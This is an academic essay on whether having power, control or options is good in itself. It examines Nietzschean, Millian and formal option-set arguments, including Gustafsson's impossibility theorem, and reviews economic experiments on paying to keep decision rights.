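*Nietzsche as Perfectionist* (2020) describes Hurka's reading of Nietzsche, which gives an argument that power is good in itself. On this reading, the human good consists in developing whatever is fundamental to human nature, which is the exercise of will to power. It follows that the best individuals are the most powerful ones.

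Both premises are open to doubt. Aristotle thought reason was fundamental to human beings, and Marx thought productive, cooperative labour was. If either was right, the same reasoning would support a different good. A Nietzschean can reply that the will to power explains more of what people do, including behaviour that seems to renounce power, such as a monk's mastery of his own appetites. But if the monk and the conqueror both express the will to power, we need a way to tell which of them has more power. And even if a tendency explained everything people do, they might be better off without it.

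Bernard Reginster's *The Affirmation of Life* (2006) interprets Nietzsche's will to power as a desire to overcome resistance in the pursuit of some other goal. A chess player who wants only to win could choose a hopeless opponent, but if she also wants to overcome resistance, she needs a good one, and once she has beaten him she will want a better one. Reginster's Nietzsche holds that overcoming resistance is good in itself. Since nobody can overcome resistance without meeting it, he values difficulty as part of what is good about a life, rather than as something to put up with for the sake of success. On this view, a life in which everything came easily would lack the good of overcoming resistance.

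The claim that people want resistance is more plausible if it is limited to activities they take up for their own sake, since someone calling an ambulance obviously doesn't want the line to be busy. Games are good evidence for this narrower claim. Hurka borrows an analysis from the philosopher Bernard Suits, on which players aim at something trivial and accept rules that forbid the easiest way of doing it. In golf, for example, players try to get a ball into a hole but may not carry it there. We still admire people who master such games, and the value of the goal can't explain why.

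Power in Reginster's sense, though, is an activity rather than an ability, so a person who is asleep doesn't have it. Ada gets none from her gate, which opens easily and which she never opens. A despot whom everyone obeys immediately also has little, which may be a welcome result, but a general who crushes a stubborn city has a great deal.

### From a means to an end

The arguments so far have said more for using power than for having it. John Stuart Mill did better on this point in the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), although he thought that happiness was the only thing desirable as an end. People first want money for what it buys, he observed, but many come to want it for itself, and the desire to possess it is often stronger than the desire to use it. He said the same of power and fame, except that these also bring some immediate pleasure. His argument, applied to power, is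 roughly this:

- Happiness is good in itself, and so are its parts.
- Some people come to desire power for its own sake, so that having it is part of their happiness and lacking it makes them unhappy.
- For those people, power is good as part of an end and no longer only as a means.

If Ada is like this, her gate is good for her even though it never moves.

The obvious objection is that wanting something for its own sake doesn't make it worth wanting, as Langton's miser shows. Many critics have accused Mill of confusing what people desire with what is desirable. Mill could reply that a miser who delights in his hoard is happier for it, however foolish he may look, and that his argument needs nothing more. But then the value of power depends on the person's attitude. Power would be worth nothing in itself to a farmer who didn't care about it, and a farmer who falsely believed that his gate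 worked might be just as happy as one whose gate did. Experiments are needed to find out how many people want control for its own sake.

Mill thought that the love of power, unlike the love of virtue, often makes people harmful to others, and he approved of it only until it does more harm than good to the general happiness. On his view, both a tyrant's enjoyment of his power and the misery of everyone he rules count.

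Shelly Kagan and Dale Dorsey suggest that a thing can also become valuable for its own sake by being useful, regardless of what anyone desires. Kagan's "Rethinking Intrinsic Value" (1998) gives the example of the pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, and Dorsey's "Can Instrumental Value Be Intrinsic?" (2012) defends the more general claim. If they are right, power is a strong candidate for this kind of value, because it is useful for almost everything.

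Valuing something for its own sake because it is useful needn't involve double counting. A critic will suspect that if Ada's gate is worth 8 tonnes of wheat a year in an uncertain climate, adding further value because the gate is so useful counts the same wheat twice. But someone who values the pen for its own sake doesn't think that emancipation did more good than it otherwise would have. She thinks that both the freedom of the people emancipated and the pen that played a part in freeing them are worth caring about.

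Even so, the pen is a doubtful model for unused power, because Lincoln did use it. If he had signed with a different pen, the first would have been just as capable of signing, but nobody would put it in a museum. The argument extends to Ada's gate only if *potential* usefulness is enough. That may be true, but the pen example doesn't support it. And where rain is certain, the gate is useful only for growing rice that Ada doesn't want, which is a weak reason to value it.

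On this approach, how much further value the tyrant's power has depends on what "useful" means. If a thing is useful when it helps its owner get what he wants, a secret police force is extremely useful. If a useful thing has to bring about something good, the tyrant's power has this further value only so far as it does some good.

### The successful tyrant

The problem is hardest for Hurka's theory of achievement, because reach and complexity are purely formal features, and a plan to torture thousands of people can have plenty of both. In *Event Summary*, Joseph Moore (2024) says one of the theory's more controversial implications is that achieving an evil goal might be no less an achievement than achieving a good one. Saying that achievements are good because they exercise reason doesn't help, since a man who carries out an intricate plan to hurt people seems to reason just as well as one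 who helps them.

One of two responses Hurka considers is that the tyrant's success is good as an achievement, but his vice is a greater evil, so the whole is bad on balance. He concedes that it may be harder to guarantee that vice outweighs achievement than that it outweighs pleasure or the fulfilment of desires. This may be hardest to guarantee when we ask whether tyranny is good *for the tyrant*. His victims' suffering easily makes the world worse overall, but it occurs in their lives, not his. Unless his vice is bad enough for him, tyranny may still be good for him on balance.

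On the other response, an evil goal cancels the value of achieving it, so the achievement has no positive value for the evil to outweigh. Hurka admits that this partly abandons the formal theory. In *Evil Achievements and the Principle of Recursion*, Bradford describes a related conflict. Hurka's recursion principle holds that pursuing something good is itself good and pursuing something bad is itself bad. But if a difficult pursuit has positive value whatever its goal, as Bradford thinks, then the pursuit in an evil achievement is good because it is difficult and bad because its goal is evil. Anyone who claims that the evil goal cancels the good part would have to explain why it makes the effort stop being valuable.

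A less direct reply grants that the tyrant gains from his power but also counts what everyone else loses. If it is good for each person to determine facts about the world, then a ruler who decides where a million people live, work and pray has deprived each of them of that good. Hurka can give this reply. According to Moore, he argued in his third lecture that states should care about the population's total achievement, so that many modest achievements may be worth more than a few outstanding ones by a privileged minority. Nietzsche, as Hurka reads him, cannot give the same reply. In *Value Theory*, Hurka attributes to him the view that a society's value depends mainly or entirely on its few most excellent members, and that everyone else should devote themselves to improving those few lives. One can reject that view and still think that power is good in itself.

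Many people will want to make the stronger claim that the tyrant's power isn't good even for him. They can do so by making the value of power conditional on its being used well, as Kant made the value of happiness conditional on a good will. This condition isn't arbitrary, since some philosophers already think that a torturer's pleasure in his victim's pain has no value at all, and they don't conclude that pleasure in general is only a means.

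But the condition does need a justification. If power is good because it lets people determine facts or overcome resistance, the tyrant's power has the feature that makes power good. The theory therefore needs a second idea, presumably from morality, to explain why his power isn't good.

The condition that power is good only when used well also makes Ada's gate worthless, because nobody uses it. To avoid this, one could say that power is good unless someone uses it badly. Then Ada's gate would keep its value and the tyrant's army would not. But a man who carries Socrates's dagger through the market, hoping to kill someone, would also keep the full value of his power if he happened not to meet anyone he wanted dead.

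A condition on the person works better than a condition on the use, so that power is good only when held by someone who would use it well. This is closer to Kant's view of happiness, since a good will is a matter of character, and it gives the right answer in all three cases. The man with the dagger and the tyrant gain nothing from their power, while Ada, if she is decent, can benefit from a gate she never opens. The condition also allows a good person's power to include the ability to do wrong. That may be an advantage, because Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, argues against the philosopher Joseph Raz that some people need access to immoral options to have an adequate range of choices.

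This is the most defensible form of the conditional view, but it only limits who can benefit from power. It gives no reason to think that Ada gains anything from the gate, however decent she is.

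## Can the intrinsic value of having options be stated without contradiction?

If Ada gains something from a gate she never opens, then an option can be worth having even for someone who doesn't take it. Economists and philosophers make this claim precise by comparing option sets. A person's option set contains all the alternatives they can end up with, exactly one of which will happen. Where rain is certain, Ada's option set is {wheat, rice} and Ben's is {wheat}. Someone without a choice, like Ben, has an option set with only one member.

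### The best-member rule

If options matter only as means, an option set is worth exactly as much as its best member:

value of a set = value of the best option in it.

Suppose a set of options is worth as much as its best member, and wheat is worth 100 to Ada and rice 90. Then {wheat, rice} and {wheat} are both worth 100, and {rice} is worth 90. If Ada could grow only rice, she should pay up to 10 for permission to grow wheat as well, but an order to grow wheat would be worth just as much to her. The rule assumes that people know what they want and choose it. If Ada's tastes may change before she plants, she has a reason to keep rice available, as the economist David Kreps showed formally in 1979, but she still values the option for the crop she may end up growing.

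Ian Carter argues in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) that freedom also has non-specific value, the value it has simply as freedom. Carter and Costella's *Grounding Equal Freedom* (2021), an interview with Carter, adds that if freedom is valuable as such, it matters how much of it a person has, and we have to measure that amount without considering how good her options are. A measure that gave better options more weight would partly measure the value of those options instead of the amount of freedom.

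Non-specific value need not be intrinsic. Carter compares freedom with money, which is still a means even though people want it for whatever they may later desire and not just for chocolate or Mozart recordings. *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets* (Garnett 2015) lists reasons for valuing options as such, some of which are also instrumental. For example, we may be wrong about which options are best, and having alternatives insures us against the mistake. We also learn from neighbours who live differently. The example of Ada's gate requires the stronger claim that options are worth having even when nobody is mistaken, will change their mind or has anything to learn.

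### Counting options

Pattanaik and Xu (2016), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, a paper that first appeared in 1990, looked for a way to rank option sets by how much freedom they offer. They proposed three axioms:

- Any two sets with only one option offer the same freedom.
- A set of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- If we add the same new option to two sets, neither of which already contains it, the comparison between them stays the same.

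If the ranking is transitive, these axioms imply that sets must be ranked by how many options they contain. For example, {train} and {red car} offer the same freedom because each has one option. If we add a blue car to both, then {train, blue car} and {red car, blue car} must also offer the same freedom. Swapping one option at a time like this shows that all pairs are equal. Every pair offers more freedom than any single option, and adding a bicycle to both {train, blue car} and {blue car} shows that three options offer more than two. The same steps work for sets of any size.

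Pattanaik and Xu themselves noted that a train and a blue car seem to offer more freedom than two cars that differ only in colour. The third axiom seems to cause the problem, since a blue car adds less freedom for someone who already has a red one. Carter argues that the axioms conflate freedom, choice and freedom of choice. Counting options also ranks three rotten meals above two good ones. Garnett imagines choosing a can of Coke from a fridge with fifty identical cans or from one with five hundred. He defends giving the number of options some weight, but admits that any preference for the fuller fridge would be minimal at best.

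Ordinary people find counting options a more natural way to measure freedom than these examples suggest. In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira et al. surveyed 4,902 people in ten countries and found that a large majority ranked option sets by size when asked how much freedom the sets offered. This is evidence about what people mean by "more freedom", but it doesn't show that the five-hundredth can is worth anything.

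In 1998 Pattanaik and Xu proposed another rule, which counts only options that some reasonable person would rank first. This excludes the rotten meals, but Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, points out that it also has an odd result, since a generous offer can lower your freedom score. Suppose you can buy insurance or go without. Reasonable people disagree about which is better, so your option set scores two. Then someone offers you the same insurance free. Every reasonable person would now take the free policy, so the score falls to one.

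It is also hard to say which preferences are reasonable. Using a person's actual preferences avoids that problem but creates another. *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* (Costella, 2023) gives the example of Bob, who wants to be a doctor until a new government closes the medical schools, and then comes to prefer farming. If only Bob's favourite options count, he regains his lost freedom just by changing his mind. Costella proposes using Bob's preferences to judge which options help him express himself by choosing, rather than which ones satisfy him.

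### Gustafsson's theorem

Gustafsson argues that choosing a different measure would not solve the problem. He sets out five conditions that he thinks anyone who believes freedom of choice has intrinsic value should accept. In these conditions, "better" means "offers intrinsically better freedom of choice", not better overall.

- **Diversity:** if it can be rational to prefer x to y and also rational to prefer y to x, then {x, y} is better than {x}.
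- **Dominated options:** adding options doesn't make a set better if every rational person would prefer some option already in the set to all of the new ones.
- **Harmlessness:** adding options never makes a set worse.
- **Parity:** no set with only one option is better than another set with only one option.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

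Each condition is attractive on its own. Amartya Sen illustrates the condition on dominated options with a buyer who is offered a second car just like the first except for a defective gearbox. The second car hardly improves the buyer's opportunities. Parity seems right because someone with only one option has no choice, however pleasant that option is.

The proof also needs an existence assumption, that there are cases in which rational people can disagree about two options but must all prefer a third to both. For example, buying insurance costs money and skipping it is risky, so rational people can disagree about which is better, but everyone should prefer to get it free. Sugden's example is a dental operation with three possible versions, one painful, one with side effects, and one with neither.

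The contradiction takes seven steps:

1. {buy, skip, free} is at least as good as {free}, by harmlessness.
2. {buy, skip, free} is not better than {free}, because buying and skipping are dominated.
3. So {free} and {buy, skip, free} are equally good.
4. {buy, skip, free} is at least as good as {buy, skip}, by harmlessness.
5. {buy, skip} is better than {buy}, by diversity.
6. So {free} is better than {buy}, by transitivity.
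7. But {free} is not better than {buy}, by parity.

Getting free insurance is a better *outcome* than having to buy it. But under step 6, it is also better in terms of freedom of choice, even though neither situation involves any choice.

The proof shows that at least one of the conditions or the existence assumption is false, but not which one. Gustafsson rejects the diversity condition, because it is the only one that requires any option set to offer better freedom of choice than another. If no set offers any intrinsically valuable freedom of choice, the other four conditions hold trivially. He concludes that freedom of choice is valuable only as a means.

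Peter Jones and Robert Sugden published a similar theorem in 1982. In their example, a prison stops locking its cells at night, but guards will shoot any prisoner who goes out. On their principles, adding the option of staying to {get shot} improves the prisoner's freedom of choice, because a reasonable person could prefer to stay, but adding the option of getting shot to {stay} does not improve it. It follows that {stay} offers better freedom of choice than {get shot}, although neither set offers any choice. Gustafsson thinks a believer in freedom of choice could reply that the option to stay improves the prisoner's prospects, not the value of his choice. That reply does not work against his own theorem, because the only choice it assumes to be valuable is one about which rational people can disagree.

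Sugden objected that Gustafsson's method could also be used to infer that democracy has no intrinsic value, since Kenneth Arrow showed that no way of combining voters' rankings meets a short list of plausible conditions. Gustafsson answers that democracy probably is valuable only as a means, and that one of Arrow's conditions has little to recommend it. The second answer is stronger, but it applies equally to his own theorem. Someone who believes that choice has intrinsic value can reject one of Gustafsson's conditions, if it has little to recommend it, rather than give up the belief.

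### Options that nobody should take

Hurka rejects the condition on dominated options. On his view, someone who takes the free insurance when she could have bought it or gone without is responsible for refusing both alternatives, so Step 2 fails.

Gustafsson replies with the case of an employer who tells an employee that she may keep her salary or take any lower one, with no pressure to accept a cut. She now has many more options, and they aren't trivial, since a large pay cut would change her life. But it's hard to believe that the employer has given her anything of intrinsic value.

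He also has a more general argument, which adds the dominated options in two stages. He starts with {free} and adds two other free policies, so similar to the first that it would be irrational to care which one you got. This shouldn't make your freedom of choice any more valuable. He then makes the two new policies worse, until one is the same as buying insurance and the other is the same as going without it. Making options worse, without adding any, shouldn't increase the value of your freedom of choice either. So {buy, skip, free} is no better than {free}.

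Cote rejects both stages. He argues that even a choice between near-duplicates makes a tiny difference to your life, for which you are responsible. Once two of the policies become worse, your choice matters much more, so you are responsible for more. People do make irrational choices, and we hold them responsible for those too. Someone might even take pride in avoiding a mistake that others make. Cote adds that on David Hume's view of rationality, no preference is irrational merely because of what it is for, so no option is dominated in Gustafsson's sense. Gustafsson's answer to Humeans is that their view can't explain why the car with the defective gearbox adds nothing.

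Cote's reply to the second stage is persuasive as a point about responsibility. A person who could have ruined herself and didn't is responsible for more than a person who never had the chance. It's less clear that this extra responsibility is good for her. The employee, for example, might reasonably not care that she is responsible for not having cut her own pay.

Cote also shows that one can reject this condition without falling into some other contradiction. He measures the intrinsic value of the freedom an option set offers as

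(diversity − 1) × (sum of the options' quality scores).

A set with one option has a diversity score of 1, and the score rises as the set becomes larger and more varied. An option's quality score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how often its availability is enough to make a person responsible for choosing something else. For example, we excuse someone for lying if the only alternative was a broken arm, but not if it was a free holiday.

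With invented numbers, suppose that buying and skipping each have a quality of 0.9 and free insurance has a quality of 1, and that the diversity of {buy, skip} is 1.8 and that of all three options is 2.2. Then:

- {buy} and {free} both score 0.
- {buy, skip} scores 0.8 × 1.8 = 1.44.
- {buy, skip, free} scores 1.2 × 2.8 = 3.36.

This ranking satisfies diversity, harmlessness, parity and transitivity. It violates only the condition on dominated options, because adding the options of buying and skipping to {free} raises the score from 0 to 3.36. Simple counting avoids the contradiction in the same way.

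So the intrinsic value of having options can be stated consistently, but doing so requires a stronger claim than that dominated options add a little value. If the other conditions hold, {buy, skip, free} must be worth at least as much as {buy, skip}, while {free} is worth no more than {buy}. Adding the two dominated options to {free} must therefore add at least as much value as there was in having the choice between buying and skipping. That remains true even if the free policy comes with a gift of a million pounds, so that no sensible person would choose either of the others.

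A defender might say that dominated options add value only when they increase variety. Gustafsson replies that the two dominated options are attractive because buying is safe and skipping is cheap, and the free policy is already both. If variety is measured by attractive features, adding the two options doesn't increase it, and the contradiction returns. Cote's measure avoids this because it counts how much the options differ, including the ways in which some are worse.

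### Two ideas of valuable choice

Another way to avoid the contradiction is to reject harmlessness. The free offer makes a serious decision trivial, and someone who values serious decisions may think something has been lost. Gustafsson replies with a case in which every rational person slightly prefers the free policy to her favourite of the other two, while rational people disagree strongly about whether to buy or skip. On this view, adding the free policy would destroy a valuable choice in return for a tiny improvement in the outcome, so having the extra option should be worse overall. Gustafsson thinks no liberal should accept that giving people another good option, with everything else unchanged, makes things worse.

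The reply is strong, but it doesn't count against everyone who would give up something to have a choice. Gustafsson himself sees nothing unreasonable in preferring a choice between two options to having to accept a third that is very slightly better than either. Ada might likewise give up a little wheat for the right to decide what to grow. It is stranger to say that she is worse off because someone offered her a better seed that she is free to refuse.

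Sen seems to reject parity. Suppose you would choose to spend Sunday reading Shakespeare's *Cymbeline*. An order to read it takes away some of your freedom, but Sen thinks it would be absurd to say that it leaves you just as unfree as an order to read the memoirs of a matinee idol. Gustafsson answers that Sen must mean the freedom to lead the life you would choose, which is broader than freedom of choice. Neither order leaves you any choice, so the two situations can't differ in the value of the choice they offer.

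Gustafsson supports this with Moore's principle about internal properties, but parity doesn't require that principle. Neither case contains a choice that could have value, whatever the value of a choice depends on.

Jones and Sugden explain the paradox differently. They think "valuable choice" covers two ideas, and that we switch between them as we consider the conditions. An option set may be valuable because it can satisfy many different reasonable preferences, or because it requires a person to make a significant decision. Each idea gives a consistent ranking:

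| Idea of valuable choice | Ranking, best first | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying many reasonable preferences | {free} and {buy, skip, free}; {buy, skip}; {buy} | Parity |
| Requiring a significant decision | {buy, skip}; the other three sets, all equal | Harmlessness |

Gustafsson answers that the contradiction returns once we combine the two ideas into an overall value of freedom of choice. But it returns only if the combined value satisfies all five conditions, and Jones and Sugden have no reason to expect it to. We could score each set on each idea and add the scores, and the totals would rank the sets without contradiction.

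Their explanation still doesn't help much with intrinsic value. An option set that can satisfy many reasonable preferences is good because people with those preferences would get what they want, so the options are valuable as means. This is the best-member rule applied to all the preferences a person might reasonably have. Only the significant decision is a plausible candidate for intrinsic value, and anyone who claims it has that value must explain why a slightly better offer can make a person worse off.

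The remaining ways to avoid the contradiction are less promising. Matthew Kramer denies that there are any one-option sets, since a person who is free to do something is also free not to do it. But an option set can include things that happen to a person, such as automatic enrolment in a state insurance scheme. Others might reject transitivity, on the grounds that how we weigh the features of options varies with a person's values and her society's customs. Gustafsson replies that we can hold these fixed throughout the example.

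### From choice to power

Gustafsson's theorem and Cote's reply are not about power itself, so applying them to power takes a further argument, which is that someone with only one option has no power over which outcome occurs. In Carter and Costella's interview, Carter observes that the choices people have include powers as well as freedoms, which offers some support for comparing having options with having power.

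Suppose rain is certain and wheat and rice are equally profitable, so rational farmers can disagree about which to grow. If power is good in itself, Ada's power to choose between them should make {wheat, rice} better than {wheat}. Now suppose a new bean earns twice as much for half the work, so every rational farmer would prefer it to both. If adding the ability to grow wheat and rice to {bean} contributes nothing, and gaining an ability never makes a person's power less valuable, the same seven steps imply that a farmer who can grow only beans has more valuable power over her crop than one who can grow only wheat. This is a contradiction, because neither farmer has any power over her crop.

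Power differs from freedom of choice in that it lasts longer than a single situation. When her four colleagues all agree, the committee member in Barry's example can't change the result, but she still has one vote in five. Two people who each face only one option today may therefore differ in their lasting power. This difference doesn't remove the contradiction, because we can suppose that the bean farmer and the wheat farmer have the same lasting powers in every other part of their lives, and the theorem still implies that the bean farmer's power over her crop is more valuable.

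Power over an outcome is also often partial. A nurse may be able to raise a patient's chance of recovery only from 50 to 80 per cent. Her option set would have to contain chances of outcomes rather than outcomes, but the same problem could arise. Rational people might disagree about which of two treatments with different risks is better, yet all prefer a third that is safer and more effective than both.

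The theorem doesn't affect the view that power is good only when used, because that view needn't rank option sets at all.

Those who think that merely having power is good in itself have most reason to reject the condition on dominated options. A general who can destroy his own capital seems to have more power than one who can't, even though no sane general would do it. But if the other conditions hold, those who reject this one must also say that such extra power can be worth having for its own sake. On their view, a farmer who is certain to grow beans gains at least as much from being able to plant two inferior crops as Ada gains from being able to choose between wheat and rice.

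## Do people value control for its own sake?

If power is good in itself, Ada has some reason to pay for a gate that never improves her harvest. Since the early 2010s, economists have run experiments to find out whether real people pay for such control. The main difficulty is that control is usually also useful. A manager who refuses to hand a decision to a colleague may simply expect the colleague to decide badly. Economists therefore have to measure what control is worth to each person as a means, then test whether they give up more than that to keep it.

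### The price of handing over a decision

For *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013) ran an experiment with students in Zurich. Each "principal" started with the right to make decisions about a project and could pass that right to another student, the "agent". Whoever held the right chose between two versions of the project, one better for the principal and one better for the agent. They also chose the project's chance of success, paying more for a higher chance.

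In one of the ten games, the principal received 220 points if the project succeeded in her preferred version, 190 if it succeeded in the agent's, and 100 if it failed. A 60 per cent chance of success cost 36 points. A principal who kept the right and bought this chance would get 184 points after a success and 64 after a failure, or 136 on average.

If she handed over the right to decide, the agent would bear the cost, but he would probably choose the version he preferred, and she didn't know what chance of success he would pay for. The experimenters asked her for the lowest chance at which she would let him decide. If the chance he had already secretly committed to was at least as high as her minimum, he got the right, and otherwise she kept it. Her best policy was to name the chance at which she didn't mind who decided, because a higher figure might leave her with a decision she would rather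 have given away, and a lower one might do the reverse.

A principal who cares only about her average payoff should name 40 per cent, because

0.4 × 190 + 0.6 × 100 = 136,

which is what she gets by keeping the right. Suppose she names 60 per cent instead. Handing over the decision at that point would give her

0.6 × 190 + 0.4 × 100 = 154.

If she is indifferent between 154 points without the right and 136 points with it, the right must be worth 18 points to her.

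Averages can mislead, though, because people dislike risk to different degrees and may care what the agent earns. In the second part of the experiment, each principal therefore valued two lotteries from each game, the "control lottery" she would face if she kept the right and the "delegation lottery" she would face if the agent only just met her requirement. She saw all twenty lotteries in random order, with no mention of projects or agents, and stated the smallest certain payment she would accept in place of each. The computer drew a random offer. She received the offer if it was at least as large as the amount she had stated, and otherwise she played the lottery, so she had nothing to gain by misstating that amount.

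These lotteries had the same possible payoffs for her and for another person as in the first part, but no decision right came with them. So:

value of the right = price of delegation lottery − price of control lottery.

A principal's dislike of risk or concern for the agent's earnings doesn't create a gap, because it is the same in both parts. Her expectations about what the agent will do don't create one either, because they don't affect the point at which she is indifferent.

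On average, principals valued the delegation lotteries 16.7 per cent more than the control lotteries. Of the 69 principals, 83 per cent valued the delegation lotteries more and 16 per cent valued them less. The average difference was in the same direction in all ten games. The lotteries' average payoffs also differed, by 7.1 per cent. Principals had set those payoffs through their choices in the first part, so mistakes in pricing lotteries can't explain the whole result.

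Doubling all the payoffs roughly doubled the value of the right. Principals also valued the right more when their interests were closer to the agent's. We would expect the opposite if they enjoyed overriding someone else's wishes. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people are more comfortable making a decision that also suits the other person. Conflict makes control more useful, which may be why we expect people to care about it most in a dispute.

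Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated the experiment in Cologne and found almost the same gap, 17.0 per cent, among 60 individual principals. They also had 30 two-student teams make the principal's decisions jointly, and the average gap was 17.6 per cent. But it was only 8.6 per cent in the 21 teams where neither member reported feeling excluded or giving up, compared with 38.7 per cent in the other nine. For those 21 teams, the gap was not significantly different from zero in four of the ten games.

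Buffat and colleagues studied only nine teams and sorted them by what their members reported afterwards. Disagreement may make people cling to a decision, but people who tend to do so may also be more likely to disagree. The teams in conflict also talked less before making proposals, so they may have chosen their requirements less carefully.

### Betting on oneself

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) had participants preview quiz questions for themselves and a partner, and estimate the chance that each would be answered correctly. Participants then made a series of choices between a bet that paid if they got their own question right and one that paid if their partner got theirs right. They bet on themselves 64.9 per cent of the time, compared with the 56.4 per cent that would have maximised their expected earnings, given their own estimates. The average participant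 was willing to give up 8 to 15 per cent of the expected earnings from the bets to keep control.

Participants answered all their own quiz questions whichever bets they chose, so someone who bet on her partner used her abilities just as much as someone who bet on herself, but her own answer did not affect what that bet paid. The experiment is therefore a fairly direct test of whether people want their own actions to determine an outcome.

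In the 2012 version of the study, people differed in how much they would pay for control. Most behaved as if they had a fixed price, and the most common price was zero. When the two bets' chances of winning differed by more than 20 percentage points, participants almost always took the better bet. When the chances were within 10 points of each other, they bet on themselves 12 points more often than their estimates justified.

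People may also prefer to bet on themselves because they know more about their abilities than about a stranger's. To test this, the researchers gave some participants their partner's own estimate, the partner's score on an earlier quiz and the share of previous participants who had answered the question correctly. The average price that individuals put on control didn't fall. But across all choices, the excess of bets on oneself fell from 4.4 percentage points in the basic version to 0.4. Owens and colleagues attribute much of this drop to a few participants who repeatedly bet on their partners, but the drop leaves some doubt about how well the result holds when people know more about the other person.

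### Two equally good options

A newer method is simpler and closer to Ada's choice between equally profitable crops. *Choosing (not) to choose* (Freundt, Herz and Kopp, 2026) reports two online experiments with 1,422 people. Each person first made ten choices between lotteries, which the researchers used to find two that she liked equally. They then measured how much she would pay to choose between those two herself rather than have someone else choose for her. Since she liked both equally, the right to choose was worth nothing to her as a means.

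Of the participants, 53.8 per cent would pay to choose, 27.1 per cent would pay *not* to choose, and 19.1 per cent would pay nothing either way. Across all participants, the average amount they would pay to choose was 5 per cent of the lottery's expected value. Those who wanted to choose would pay 14 per cent on average, and those who preferred not to would pay 9 per cent to avoid it.

The average price was 5.6 per cent among the half of the participants whose choices were most consistent. If the researchers misjudged which lotteries these people liked equally, choosing would have had some practical benefit, but Freundt and colleagues calculate that any such benefit was below 1 per cent. A laboratory experiment with students gave similar results. Freundt and Herz's *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, a related study of nine countries, found that the preference was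 widespread but varied greatly between them.

### What people want when they want control

Bartling and colleagues could not tell whether their principals liked having control or disliked being under someone else's. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated the delegation game with 274 principals in France and Japan. The agent was either a person, a computer program, or a program that decided on behalf of a passive person who received the agent's payoff.

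With the program alone, a principal who keeps the decision gains no power over anyone and escapes no one's interference. The researchers call any value the right still has in this case self-reliance, the desire to carry out one's own decision. Adding the passive person gives the principal power over somebody's earnings. Replacing the program with a human agent gives her another person's decisions to avoid. Subtracting one result from another therefore gives a separate estimate, in points, for each motive:

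| Motive | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reliance | 36.5 | 40.9 |
| Power over another person | 5.9 | −9.5 |
| Independence from another person | −1.1 | −12.1 |

Only self-reliance was clearly different from zero. The two negative figures for Japan are significant only at the 10 per cent level.

The subtraction makes the result for self-reliance less secure than it looks. If the delegation game makes people ask too much of the agent, perhaps because it is complicated, that error will appear in all three versions. It will cancel out of the estimates for power and independence but remain in the estimate for self-reliance. Ferreira and colleagues tested several alternative explanations, including a dislike of leaving things to chance, and found no support for them. They also describe the setting as abstract and demanding for participants.

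Other experiments give more weight to independence. *Decision Rights* (Neri and Rommeswinkel) found that most participants valued decision rights because they disliked other people interfering in their outcomes, rather than because they enjoyed freedom of choice or power over others. When Freundt and colleagues replaced the human delegate with a coin toss, the average amount people paid to choose fell by half but stayed above zero. So people seem to pay partly to keep the decision from another person and partly to make it themselves. *On the economic value of decision rights* (Meemann, 2023) found that dislike of interference mattered when people stood to lose money, while a preference for self-determination mattered more generally.

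### Power over strangers

Experiments designed to test directly whether people want power over others for its own sake have found that more people do than those results might suggest. In *Preferences for Power*, Pikulina and Tergiman (2019) developed a game in which a substantial fraction of people accepted lower payoffs in return for power over someone else's payoff, with no other benefit to themselves. They valued this power more when they determined the other person's outcome directly, and how much they valued it also depended on how much discretion they had.

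Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025), in *Who wants Power?*, removed participants' own earnings from the decision. They recruited 1,800 people in six countries to divide points between two strangers. One option gave each stranger 2,000 points, and the second gave one stranger 3,000 and the other a varying amount. The researchers varied that amount to find two divisions that a participant liked equally. They then asked what she would pay to choose between them for two new strangers, rather than let another participant choose. She decided in private, so she couldn't gain status by it.

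Of the 1,514 people for whom the researchers could find two such divisions, 41.4 per cent paid to keep this power, 39.8 per cent put no value on it and 18.8 per cent paid to be rid of it. The average price was 2.5 per cent of the sum they had been given. These figures may help explain why Ferreira and colleagues, who compared groups of about forty to sixty people in each country, found no clear effect of power. An average over so few people could easily miss a taste for power, since many people are indifferent to it and some would rather not have it.

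People who paid more for power over strangers also put less weight on equality when dividing the points. They were more favourable to rule by strong leaders or the army and less favourable to democracy. These are correlations, and the power at stake was small, but they are a reason to distinguish the desire to run one's own life from the desire to run other people's.

### Overconfidence, blame and habit

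Overconfidence is a poor explanation for most of these results. In the quiz experiment, participants stated their chances of success before they knew about the bets, so the researchers could allow for overconfidence. Those stated chances may even have caused some of the desire for control to be counted as confidence. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* points out that someone who gives herself a 60 per cent chance may still prefer a bet on herself to a random draw with a 70 per cent chance. Researchers who infer her confidence from that choice will overestimate it. In the delegation game, success depended on dice rather than skill, and 91 per cent of principals refused to pay anything to roll the dice themselves, which suggests that most did not think they could influence the roll.

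A wish to avoid responsibility and blame would make control less attractive. Bartling and colleagues cite an experiment in which some people handed over a choice between a fair and an unfair division of money, although they gained nothing by it. Such a wish can't explain why most people pay to keep control, but it may explain why the decision right was worth less to them when interests conflicted, and why some people paid not to choose.

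None of these designs rules out habit as an explanation. Outside the laboratory, people who let others decide for them often do worse, so someone might learn to hold on to decisions and keep doing so even where it makes no difference. Habitual wariness of other people would also explain why participants paid less to keep a decision from a coin than from another person. But control is most useful when interests conflict, so the habit should be strongest there, and Bartling and colleagues found the reverse. Discomfort about overriding the other person might have hidden the habit in their experiment, but habit does not obviously explain their result.

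### Valued and valuable

If Ada's attitudes were like those in the experiment by Freundt and colleagues, she would probably buy her gate. She would lose 2 tonnes a year on it overall, which is less than 5 per cent of her 92-tonne harvest, or 4.6 tonnes. This predicts what she would do but doesn't settle whether the gate is worth buying.

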